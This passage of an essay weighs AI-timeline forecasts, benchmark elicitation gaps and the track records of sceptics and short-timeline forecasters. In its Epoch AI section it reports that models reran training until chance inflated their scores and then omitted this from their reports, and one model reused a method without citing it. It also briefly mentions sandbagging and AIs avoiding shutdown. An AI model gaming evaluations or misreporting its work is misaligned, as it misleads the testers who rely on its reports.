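Comparing the best score in each column, 62.7% and 99.9%, slightly overstates the gap because the two runs used different levels of effort. The gap was 36 points when both runs used maximum effort and more than twice as large at low effort, so a model's elicitation gap can vary with effort. Extra spending can't explain the gap, because at maximum effort the run with the adapter cost about $17,300 and the standard run about $26,100.

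Oddly, the model did better in the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because, with no private reasoning, it did its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so chance may also explain some of the difference.

We need to know whether the Standard harness changed between July and September to separate the effect of the new model from that of the set-up. The published descriptions mostly agree. According to the prompt in the technical report, the model's whole reply carries over to the next turn. In July the model could see its moves and notes but not its private reasoning, and in ARC Prize's September description it also carries forward notes that it chooses to keep. The harnesses may differ in how long this material lasts, since the July harness eventually dropped old messages, whereas the September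 description says that notes last throughout a game.

On 14 April, ARC Prize changed the human baseline used in scoring from the second-best player on each level to the median player, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize estimated that this and a related change raised scores by about half a point, which is far too little to matter here. The changelog has no later entry, but it covers the software that runs the games, not the test harness. A substantial change to the harness seems unlikely but remains possible. ARC Prize could settle the question by running GPT-5.6 Sol again in the current version.

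If the harness stayed the same, the new model raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, about 60% of the total rise, and the better set-up then raised it to 98.6%. The split depends on which change is counted first. If Sol would also have scored about 38% on the semi-private games with the better settings, counting the set-up first gives the model about two-thirds of the rise. Either way, most of the gain came from the new model, and someone who claimed in July that Sol could already play these games at human level would have been wrong.

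The models tested in March may have had a large elicitation gap, or they may have done badly in any set-up. A different model's later success doesn't settle this, because it supports only the claim that a later model would do better.

By November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all passed 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Other recent models still scored close to zero, including Inkling 2 Small, which scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 but 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. The list does not show which harness ARC Prize used for each score, so readers can't tell from it whether such a model lacks the ability or lost its reasoning between moves.

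### ARC Prize's failed expectation

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to remain less efficient than people, and its staff thought that even an AI that could finish the games might need far more exploration. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline was demanding because it was the median among only the players who had finished the level.

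ARC Prize reported this failure and revised its view. Brute-force methods still waste actions, but once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The organisers say they made clear at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The decision is also consistent with Chollet's argument in March that any true AGI would eventually solve the games because ordinary people can, which implies that solving them is necessary for AGI but not that it is sufficient.

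So failing the test can show that a system is not an AGI, while passing it is only modest evidence that it is one. But failing a necessary condition doesn't show how far a system is from meeting it. The Decoder reported in March that the test's creators took the scores below 1% as a measure of how far AI remained from human-like adaptability. Within six months, a model scored 99.9%. People who became more confident of long timelines because of the March scores should have lost at least some of that confidence in September.

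### A training method that models could not rediscover

In other cases, a large budget and extra help have not closed the gap. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can invent a method for training other models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and had no internet access. They had to beat a strong existing method. For comparison, Epoch AI used SDPO, a recent technique from human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

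On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar running times. The gain seems to have come from copying methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, although their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A tester who trusted the reports would have credited the models with an ability they had not shown.

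Epoch AI then made the task easier. The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and both showed signs of recalling it. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 started to build it but stopped after several bad results. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result.

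This is stronger evidence than a single low score, because the extra help supplied much of the ability being tested. If the models had failed only for lack of the right idea, giving them the idea should have been enough. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

SDPO was a hard idea to match, though, since it worked well enough to publish. Many human researchers with the same budget would presumably also have failed. The test covers only one invention, and a better scaffold might have helped. Owen and Bye themselves stress how fast models are improving.

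A second study supports the same conclusion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors, who graded the work, judged that the agents had made little progress on the questions. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* leaves open how quickly better training and scaffolds could overcome these limits. This caution is reasonable, since two papers are a small sample.

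### When no failure can count

Someone determined to defend short AGI timelines could still blame the set-up in both studies. OpenAI's two settings show that an unnoticed fault can lower a model's score by more than half. But if only a success can show that a set-up was good enough, then every failure counts as evidence of a poor set-up, and no result can show that a model lacks an ability.

The sociologist Harry Collins described the same circle in physics and called it the experimenter's regress. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported that his detectors had picked up gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. They needed to know whether such waves were reaching the Earth to decide whose detectors worked, but they needed a working detector to find out.

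Physicists can partly avoid this circularity by calibrating a detector: they feed it a pulse of known energy and check whether the pulse registers. Collins objected that this assumes the artificial pulse resembles a real gravitational wave. Password-locked models can be used to calibrate elicitation methods in a similar way, and the same objection applies.

Testers can avoid this circular reasoning in other ways. They can specify the set-up, including its memory settings, before they see the score. They can also look for faults in the records of a run. OpenAI's staff, for example, could see that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning before they knew how much the score would rise. Testers can also give the model a task of the same length and format that it is certainly able to do. If it fails that too, the set-up is probably at fault.

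Repeated failures to elicit an ability are also evidence that the model lacks it, even though no single failure is decisive. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden ability, and that each serious attempt to improve the set-up has a 50% chance of revealing the ability if it exists. The table shows how the forecaster's probability should drop with each failed attempt, and how much more slowly it drops if each attempt has only a 10% chance of revealing the ability.

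| Failed attempts | 50% chance of revealing it each time | 10% chance each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 47% |
| 2 | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 3% | 37% |

The forecaster can therefore defend the claim that the model has a hidden ability by saying that good set-ups are very hard to find. But an ability that five competent teams can't bring out is of little practical use for now, and a forecast of AGI within a few years depends on abilities that people can use.

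These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but the low ARC-AGI-3 scores in the spring all came from one harness. Testing ten more models with that harness would have added little evidence about whether it was sound.

A model may also deliberately hold back, in which case improving the set-up may not raise its score.

Epoch AI's next step would be to repeat its test with another recent invention that the newest models have not seen, and to let several teams prepare scaffolds on older inventions beforehand. It could also give human researchers the same budget. If the models still fell far short of the researchers with every scaffold, people with short timelines could no longer reasonably blame the set-up. People with long timelines would have to accept that the October result had underestimated what models could do if even one scaffold let a model match the researchers.

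## How the two camps' records look under these tests

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI research in 1965. He accused researchers of protecting a failing idea, and later borrowed Lakatos's term to call symbolic AI a degenerating research programme. He was mostly right about the method, but that was little evidence of how long AI would take.

### Dreyfus and symbolic AI

Symbolic AI was an attempt to produce intelligence by giving computers symbols that stand for things and rules for manipulating them. The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus describe it as one of two rival programmes that emerged in the early 1950s. The other was based on modelling the brain. *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (Dreyfus 1998) lists early successes of the symbolic programme, which included solving puzzles, playing games and proving theorems. Around 1970 a program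 called SHRDLU could obey commands about a simulated world of coloured blocks on a screen. Researchers hoped to reach human intelligence by building larger and larger worlds like this, and Marvin Minsky of MIT claimed that they would succeed within a generation.

They then struggled with ordinary language. Dreyfus used "degenerating" to mean that an approach with impressive results in a limited domain had stalled when researchers tried to extend it. This is looser than Lakatos's definition, which depends on whether each repair predicts new facts.

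The charge has held up well as a judgement of symbolic AI. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* quotes the historian Daniel Crevier, who credits some of Dreyfus's comments with "accuracy and perceptiveness". In 2007 Dreyfus himself said, "I figure I won and it's over". But his victory soon mattered less, because today's language models are neural networks, which descend from the other programme, the attempts to model the brain. According to the same source, he had not expected researchers to turn away from the methods he criticised.

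Symbolic methods also turned out to be useful when combined with neural networks. *What Can Computers Do Now?* argues that such hybrids are coming closer to disproving Dreyfus's claims about the limits of computers. For example, a language model wrote the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean, a symbolic system, checked it.

LeCun's claim that language models are a dead end could turn out the same way. If he is right, researchers will need another method, but they might find it in three years or in thirty.

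### How dated forecasts have scored

Several reviews have compared AI forecasts with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, covers 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

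The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel the institute set up later. The table combines results from both reports with Epoch AI's review of the survey of 421 forecasters at the end of 2024.

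| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | It did, in July 2025 |
| Subject experts, 2022 | The same | 8.6% | The same |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | When AI will solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
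| Expert panel, 2025 | AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | 60% | September 2026 |
| Survey, end of 2024 | FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Survey, end of 2024 | Score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, at the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Survey, end of 2024 | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
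| Todd, August 2025 | FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |

Most of these errors are in the same direction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters in an earlier contest had also underestimated benchmark progress, though they overestimated growth in computing power and publications. General caution about technology doesn't explain the underestimates, because the people who underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

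The tournament's AI results are weaker evidence than they look because they are not independent. Subject experts considered each of four results (the Olympiad medal and high scores on three benchmarks) two to four times as likely as superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But a single faster-than-expected trend could have produced all four, in which case the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

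A review's verdict can also depend on which predictions it covers. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the loudest public claims about AI. It had settled five by September, and only one of them had come true. The misses include the claims that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true late as a miss, whereas Todd considers how late it was. He estimates that what company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

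### Why a benchmark forecast does not test an AGI date

These reviews support the claim that most people expected too little of AI, at least on benchmarks and revenue. They don't show who is right about AGI, because two people can predict the same 94% score on FrontierMath while one expects AGI in 2028 and the other in 2045. A score of 94% then favors neither date.

In the 2024 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the rest. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI notes that people can have long timelines because they doubt that benchmarks track progress towards AGI, not because they expect low scores. Doubt about benchmarks is one of the main differences between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures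 Project and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. This finding is only indirectly relevant, because those beliefs concerned threats to humanity rather than AGI dates, and many of the short-term questions had nothing to do with AI. The institute also found that individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. By Meehl's standard, a forecaster earns little credit for a success that such a rule would also have produced.

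Benchmark results count against an AGI forecast when the forecaster gave slow progress as a reason for it. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* deserves credit for giving a precise date, but it argues partly from the claim that progress seems "actually pretty slow and incremental". That argument is much weaker now, even though the date is more than three years away.

### Long-timeline claims about what AI could not do

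Mathematics is the most awkward case for the long-timeline camp. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the progress that followed. According to Todd, Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems and a Millennium Prize problem.

Marcus's 2024 prediction about checkable methods got the direction of progress right but not its size. Anyone who uses the same auxiliary hypothesis to argue that AI will remain poor at judgment should therefore be less confident about how long that will last.

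Marcus has taken bigger risks elsewhere. At the end of 2024 he gave Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, ten sample challenges for AI, some that ordinary people could meet and others that only exceptional people could. In September 2026 Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero". Because he set the challenges in advance, critics can't accuse him of inventing them after seeing what models could do. But he is judging his own list, and some items, such as writing at the level of a Pulitzer Prize winner, need an independent jury.

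Long-timeline writers were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth and employment. But this was not a risky prediction, since most forecasters agreed with it, including Todd, who had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made a more distinctive claim. He argued that large companies were slow to use language models because it was hard to get normal, humanlike work out of the models, not because managers were too stodgy. He said the models lacked basic abilities, above all continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job. This is a better auxiliary than a general complaint about narrow tests because it names the missing ability, so researchers can see whether companies change how they work once models have it.

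### Short-timeline dates that slipped

Elon Musk's dates are the clearest example of a degenerating series in this camp. In April 2024 he expected AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, about 20 months away. His August 2026 forecast had a deadline of the end of 2027, 16 months away. The two claims are not identical, but the predicted wait hardly changed, and Marcus points out that Musk never acknowledged that the first forecast had failed.

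The AI Futures Project has also moved its dates, but it keeps a public record of them. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the median AGI dates of the project's Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the dates by which each saw a 50% chance of AGI.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
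| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported. In November 2026 the group went further and forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Several newspapers exaggerated how much later the forecasts of the scenario's authors became between April 2025 and January 2026. The 2027 in the scenario's title was their mode, the single most likely year, which can come well before the median. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance and each later year less, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2028. The newspapers compared the old mode with a new median or with a figure from the group's model. On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's date became about two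 and a half years later and Lifland's three and a half years later.

These delays were real, but the dates have moved in both directions, unlike Musk's. Still, Lifland's column shows his median moving earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that a forecaster reacted too little each time, because people who follow Bayes' rule can't know in advance which way the next evidence will move them.

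The group has graded its scenario too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, with more data, the group's estimate was 70 to 90%. The group underestimated the leading company's revenue, predicting $38 billion a year for September 2026, compared with about $65 billion for Anthropic. It also wrongly expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

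### A replaced auxiliary

The most important change was to the group's method. The simplified calculation from Kokotajlo's April figures gave a time horizon of about 88 hours at 80% reliability for the end of 2026. METR's measured figure had reached only three hours by April, and in October Todd considered six hours by December to be on track. Even Naam's benchmark-based estimate for September was well short of 88 hours, so at least one of the calculation's assumptions has to go. (The group's own model allows for faster growth later, so a low horizon now does less damage to it.)

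In August Lifland and colleagues made "coding uplift" their preferred measure instead. Uplift is the number of times faster that engineers at an AI company work with AI than without it. Let *u* be the uplift today, *U* the uplift at which AI could replace the engineers, and *d* the time in which *u* − 1 doubles. The remaining time is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated *u* at 2, *U* at 20 and *d* at five months. These values give about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028, almost exactly when he had forecast in April.

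The group gave good reasons for changing its measure, although replacing an unsuccessful measure with one that gives the same answer looks suspicious. Nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI would need to replace an engineer, and uplift is more closely related to the work in question. The group tried not to look at the results before choosing the numbers, but concedes that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

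Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon but matters less. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, while METR's trial of experienced developers implied between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low. Using 1.2 instead of 2 in the formula delays the date by a year, to about May 2029.

The new approach soon failed a test in an unexpected direction, when METR's November report implied a speed-up from AI that was very unlikely under the model. Simple extrapolations in the November update by Lifland and colleagues put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. These calculations support an early date, but they share the weaknesses of METR's report, which was the biggest single reason for the group's change of mind. The report concerns one company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times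 the historical rate.

By Lakatos's standard, the group's series is theoretically progressive because each version makes new predictions that people can check. Its empirical record is mixed. By Meehl's standard, the group has earned some right to repair its model. Williams notes that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 has held up surprisingly well, and few people expected such rapid progress at the time.

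Anthropic will have to report the success or failure of its forecast within a few months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's March 2025 statement that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, which is specific enough for outsiders to judge.

### Forecasters who accepted a loss

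In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind the password-locked models, publicly lengthened his timelines. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains that he had seen a reasonable case that models would reach eight-hour time horizons by then, but they had not. Progress was still fast, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with every 210 days historically.

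Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. For the start of 2033, he lowered it only from 50% to 45%. The size of each change fits the evidence, since a year without a big jump mainly rules out the fastest routes.

A reader offered him a reason to discount GPT-5, suggesting that OpenAI might have built it to be cheap, or to avoid alarming the public, while it worked on better models. He replied that his update did not mostly come from GPT-5, which had only prompted him to write it up (Redwood Research, 2025). The reader's suggestion may have been true, but it could not explain a whole year's results from every company.

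Greenblatt later shortened his timelines. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. In hindsight, he may have lengthened his timelines in 2025 just before progress accelerated, but that doesn't make that revision a mistake, because he could only respond to the evidence he had.

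Todd accepted a loss despite having been more optimistic than most. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He traced his errors on benchmarks to assuming that the faster progress since 2024 might slow down again, and that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is a small step, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected these assumptions, which is the kind of result Lakatos required of a repair.

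Both of them had published probabilities, which makes a loss easier to accept. Someone who has said 25% can move to 15% without abandoning everything they believed, but someone who has called a forecast fantasy can't make a similarly small concession.

### Changing definitions of AGI

Each camp accuses the other of redefining AGI. Short-timeline writers complain that whenever a model passes a test, sceptics decide that AGI requires something else. Long-timeline writers complain that forecasters treat narrower milestones, such as an automated coder, as AGI. A redefinition is degenerating by Lakatos's standard if it only removes a contradiction.

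The usual reply is that definitions improve as tests expose their faults, and this did happen with chess. In the 1960s many people thought playing chess well required general intelligence, and Dreyfus pointed out how badly computers played. In 1997 a computer beat the world champion but could do almost nothing else. People who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had learned that playing it well did not require general intelligence, and anyone could confirm this by giving the computer another task.

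The same check works for newer tests. If a model passes a test but fails at the other work the test was supposed to indicate, critics have a good reason to replace the test. If the model also does that work, a critic who still wants a new definition needs a different reason.

A forecaster who predicted AGI under one definition should still report the result under that definition before adopting a better one. In the AI Futures Project's historical table, one of Kokotajlo's early figures refers to the "point of no return", and another to the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. The group now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the movement in his median may therefore reflect changes in the question rather than in his beliefs.

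In August 2026, the group also changed its forecasts to assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is reasonable, because a government ban would be little evidence of whether a technical forecast was sound. But companies will always have delayed something, so the condition could excuse almost any forecast that turns out to be too early unless the group specifies how large a slowdown must be to count.

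### Whether the camps are real

Perhaps neither camp has been evasive, and they only seem so because different people are grouped together. Suppose Ana has always said that test questions leak, Ben has always said that the tests are narrow, and Carla has always said that high scores cost too much. After a high score on new questions, Ana concedes and stops commenting, and a journalist quotes Ben. After a result on broader tasks, Ben concedes and the journalist quotes Carla. "The sceptics" seem to have changed their excuse twice, although all three have been consistent and two have admitted they were wrong.

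AI sceptics hold different views. In 2024 the journalist Casey Newton divided the field into people who think AI is fake and people who think it is real and dangerous. Willison (2024) reports Benjamin Riley's reply that there are at least nine groups of sceptics. Riley's own list, *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, includes critics of AI in education who don't think AI is fake.

It is therefore unfair to blame one sceptic for another's failures. Ed Zitron, a well-known critic whose predictions Luu examines in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025. This counts against Zitron's judgment of technology companies, but not against LeCun's view of language models or Narayanan's view of work. Similarly, Musk's failed dates do not count against Kokotajlo. When Musk promised that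 AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027.

The objection doesn't excuse people who keep switching between borrowed arguments, though. May, in *Why smart people make weak arguments*, applies Dan Williams's phrase "a marketplace of rationalizations" to critics of AI, who can pick up other people's arguments. Someone who borrows a different critic's argument each year is evasive even if none of those critics is. People who follow short-timeline writers can do the same with explanations such as missing tools, small budgets and unreleased models. So the checklist should apply to individuals, including readers who only repeat other people's forecasts.

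Williams draws a more useful distinction within the long-timeline camp. Those he calls responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly. They don't deny abilities that models already have, confidently predict that deep learning will soon hit a wall, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. They disagree with the short-timeline camp only about speed and scale, expecting AI to automate its own development more slowly and to change society more gradually. Williams includes Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker in this group.

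This position avoids the camp's worst failures because it no longer depends on models scoring badly. But, as with Narayanan's version, high scores can hardly count against it. To keep it testable, sceptics have to say how much slower they expect progress to be. They could, for instance, give a probability for a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 and count it against their position if one arrives.

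Williams begins from a low prior because extraordinary transformations rarely happen, but he admits that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. He also concedes that the short-timeline camp is "directionally correct". By Meehl's standard, this gives the camp little credit, because a prediction that AI will become much more powerful would be directionally correct whether AGI came in 2028 or 2070.

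### A verdict on each auxiliary

The verdicts below cover how each auxiliary hypothesis has done in the cases examined so far. They don't apply to everyone who uses it, since someone can defend a sound auxiliary and still ignore it whenever they like a result.

| Auxiliary | Long-timeline camp | Short-timeline camp |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Partly sound. Leaks raised some scores, but scores on new and hidden problems kept rising. | Sound where testers compare old and new questions, but unproven as the reason for DeepSeek's weaker results on other tests. |
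| Construct validity | The best supported. AI raised software releases far less than it raised the amount of code. It degenerates when critics drop a test only because a model has passed it. | Weakly supported. Newer tools seem to help expert programmers more than the early trial suggested, but many developers avoided working without AI. |
| Heavy test-time compute | Failed as a lasting objection to o3. Within about 14 months, another model beat its score for less than $2 a puzzle. | Sound where software can recognise a right answer among many attempts. Large budgets did not rescue models in the tests of AI research. |
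| Scaffolding | Untested for the Riemann proof, because nobody has repeated such work without a mathematician's guidance. | Confirmed for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, where two general settings nearly tripled its score on the public games. |
| Elicitation gap | Weak for ARC-AGI-3, because the settings that helped were not specific to the test. More plausible where experts build a harness for particular games. | Real, but often too small. Most of the later gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from a new model, and extra help did not let models match a recent training method. |

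## Fixing the auxiliaries before the result arrives

Most of these verdicts required months of later evidence, because the people involved had rarely said beforehand what would make a test fair. Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 2010s, when researchers repeated well-known experiments and often failed to get the original results. Many psychologists responded by preregistering their studies, which means publishing the hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data. Preregistration makes it harder to pick an analysis just because it fits the data, but it doesn't settle whether a failed replication means the original result was a fluke or the repeat differed in some way that mattered.

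Uygun Tunç and Tunç point out in *A Falsificationist Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses in Social and Behavioral Sciences* that auxiliaries do little harm when researchers have checked them independently. Such checks are often impossible in fields with loosely organised theories, noisy measurements and vague concepts, a description that also fits the timelines debate. Their remedy, the Systematic Replications Framework, is a planned series of linked replications that test the alternative explanations. The series should reveal whether an effect appears only under one auxiliary.

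For example, testers could plan to rerun a model that does badly on a set of long projects, first with its private reasoning kept, then with a larger budget, then on new projects, changing one thing each time.

*Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate* argues that most replications are too muddled for this, because a different result may come from the original design, the new one or a mismatch between them. People who test AI models have an advantage because they can start the model afresh for each run, whereas a human subject remembers the first session.

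### Registering how far to trust a test

Each side could also register its auxiliaries before a test by writing down which conditions make the test fair, how likely it thinks each one is to hold, and what evidence would show that it didn't. The probabilities matter most because they limit how much either side can explain away later.

In the first Ruth and Omar example, *a* was the claim that a high score requires general ability. A high score multiplied the odds on long timelines by 1 − P(a), and on the same assumptions a low score multiplies them by 1 + P(a).

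| Registered P(a) | Odds on long timelines after a high score | After a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 0.9 | × 1.1 |
| 0.6 | × 0.4 | × 1.6 |
| 0.95 | × 0.05 | × 1.95 |

Someone with long timelines who registers 0.1 loses little if a model does well but gains just as little if it does badly, so they can't win the argument by doubting every test in advance.

Some forecasters already do part of this informally. In *zeshen's Shortform*, zeshen expects models to beat benchmarks faster than even the most optimistic people think, but expects no truly threatening intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) within ten years, misuse aside. The post gives numerical limits, such as the top 1% receiving less than 35% of income. It also predicts that benchmarks will become increasingly disconnected from reality. Because zeshen stated that doubt in advance, it can't be dismissed as an excuse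 invented after a high score, but it is harder to check than the other predictions because it has no number.

### Opponents looking for shared evidence

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

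Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group spent 31. Pairs of opponents held about 35 moderated video calls. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would usually have an answer by 2030 and might change people's estimates. The researchers turned 33 of these into quick forecasting questions and chose a few for longer study.

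The groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk. Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments well.

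One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and its absence would reassure the concerned group. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. People often argue about AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many abilities, but these were weak cruxes. The concerned group cared more about research on aligning AI with human goals, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

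Arithmetic partly explains why expected changes are small. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 25% chance and sees a 20% chance of a discovery that would lower this to 6.2%. They must then raise their estimate to 29.7% if the discovery isn't made, because the two figures, weighted by their probabilities, must average 25%. Likewise, a sceptic who starts at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%.

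The wording of the cruxes also reintroduced auxiliaries. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people may imagine different things when they consider an AI that resists shutdown. Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that defies a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless case that only technically fits the question. They could agree on the crux and then disagree about what its answer means.

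These results apply only loosely to AGI dates. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned 88%. A dispute about AGI by 2030 should have better cruxes, because a few years of evidence would cover most of the period.

### What bets settle

A bet forces both sides to agree on some wording and a deadline. Marcus and Brundage published the terms of theirs in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, a result both men agreed would be strong evidence of generality. The loser gives money to a charity the winner chooses, $20,000 if Brundage loses and $2,000 if Marcus does.

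At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Marcus should accept if he thinks Brundage's chance is anywhere below that, so we can infer little about Marcus's beliefs from the odds, and a note added to the terms includes this warning. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

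The bet was still open in December 2026. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus had predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and his own count was still close to zero in September 2026. Judges chosen by mutual agreement will make the final decision, and all five standing auxiliaries could come up in their discussions.

| Term of the bet | Auxiliary | What the judges may have to decide |
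|---|---|---|
| The AI must understand a film it has not seen, without reading reviews | Contamination | Whether the plot was in its training data |
| It must quickly learn almost any new video game | Construct validity | Whether success on ARC-AGI-3's grid games is enough |
| Each task should cost no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks | Heavy test-time compute | Whether failed attempts count towards the cost |
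| People may tailor a system to a task to some degree | Scaffolding | How much tailoring is too much |
| A task counts if it is feasible, even if no system has attempted it | Elicitation gap | What an untried system could have done |

The parties have already had to revise the terms. After the mathematician Daniel Litt questioned the task of converting published proofs into a form that a computer can check, they limited it to proofs that rely on already formalised mathematics or need only a little further reading. The published terms leave the number of pages of further reading blank.

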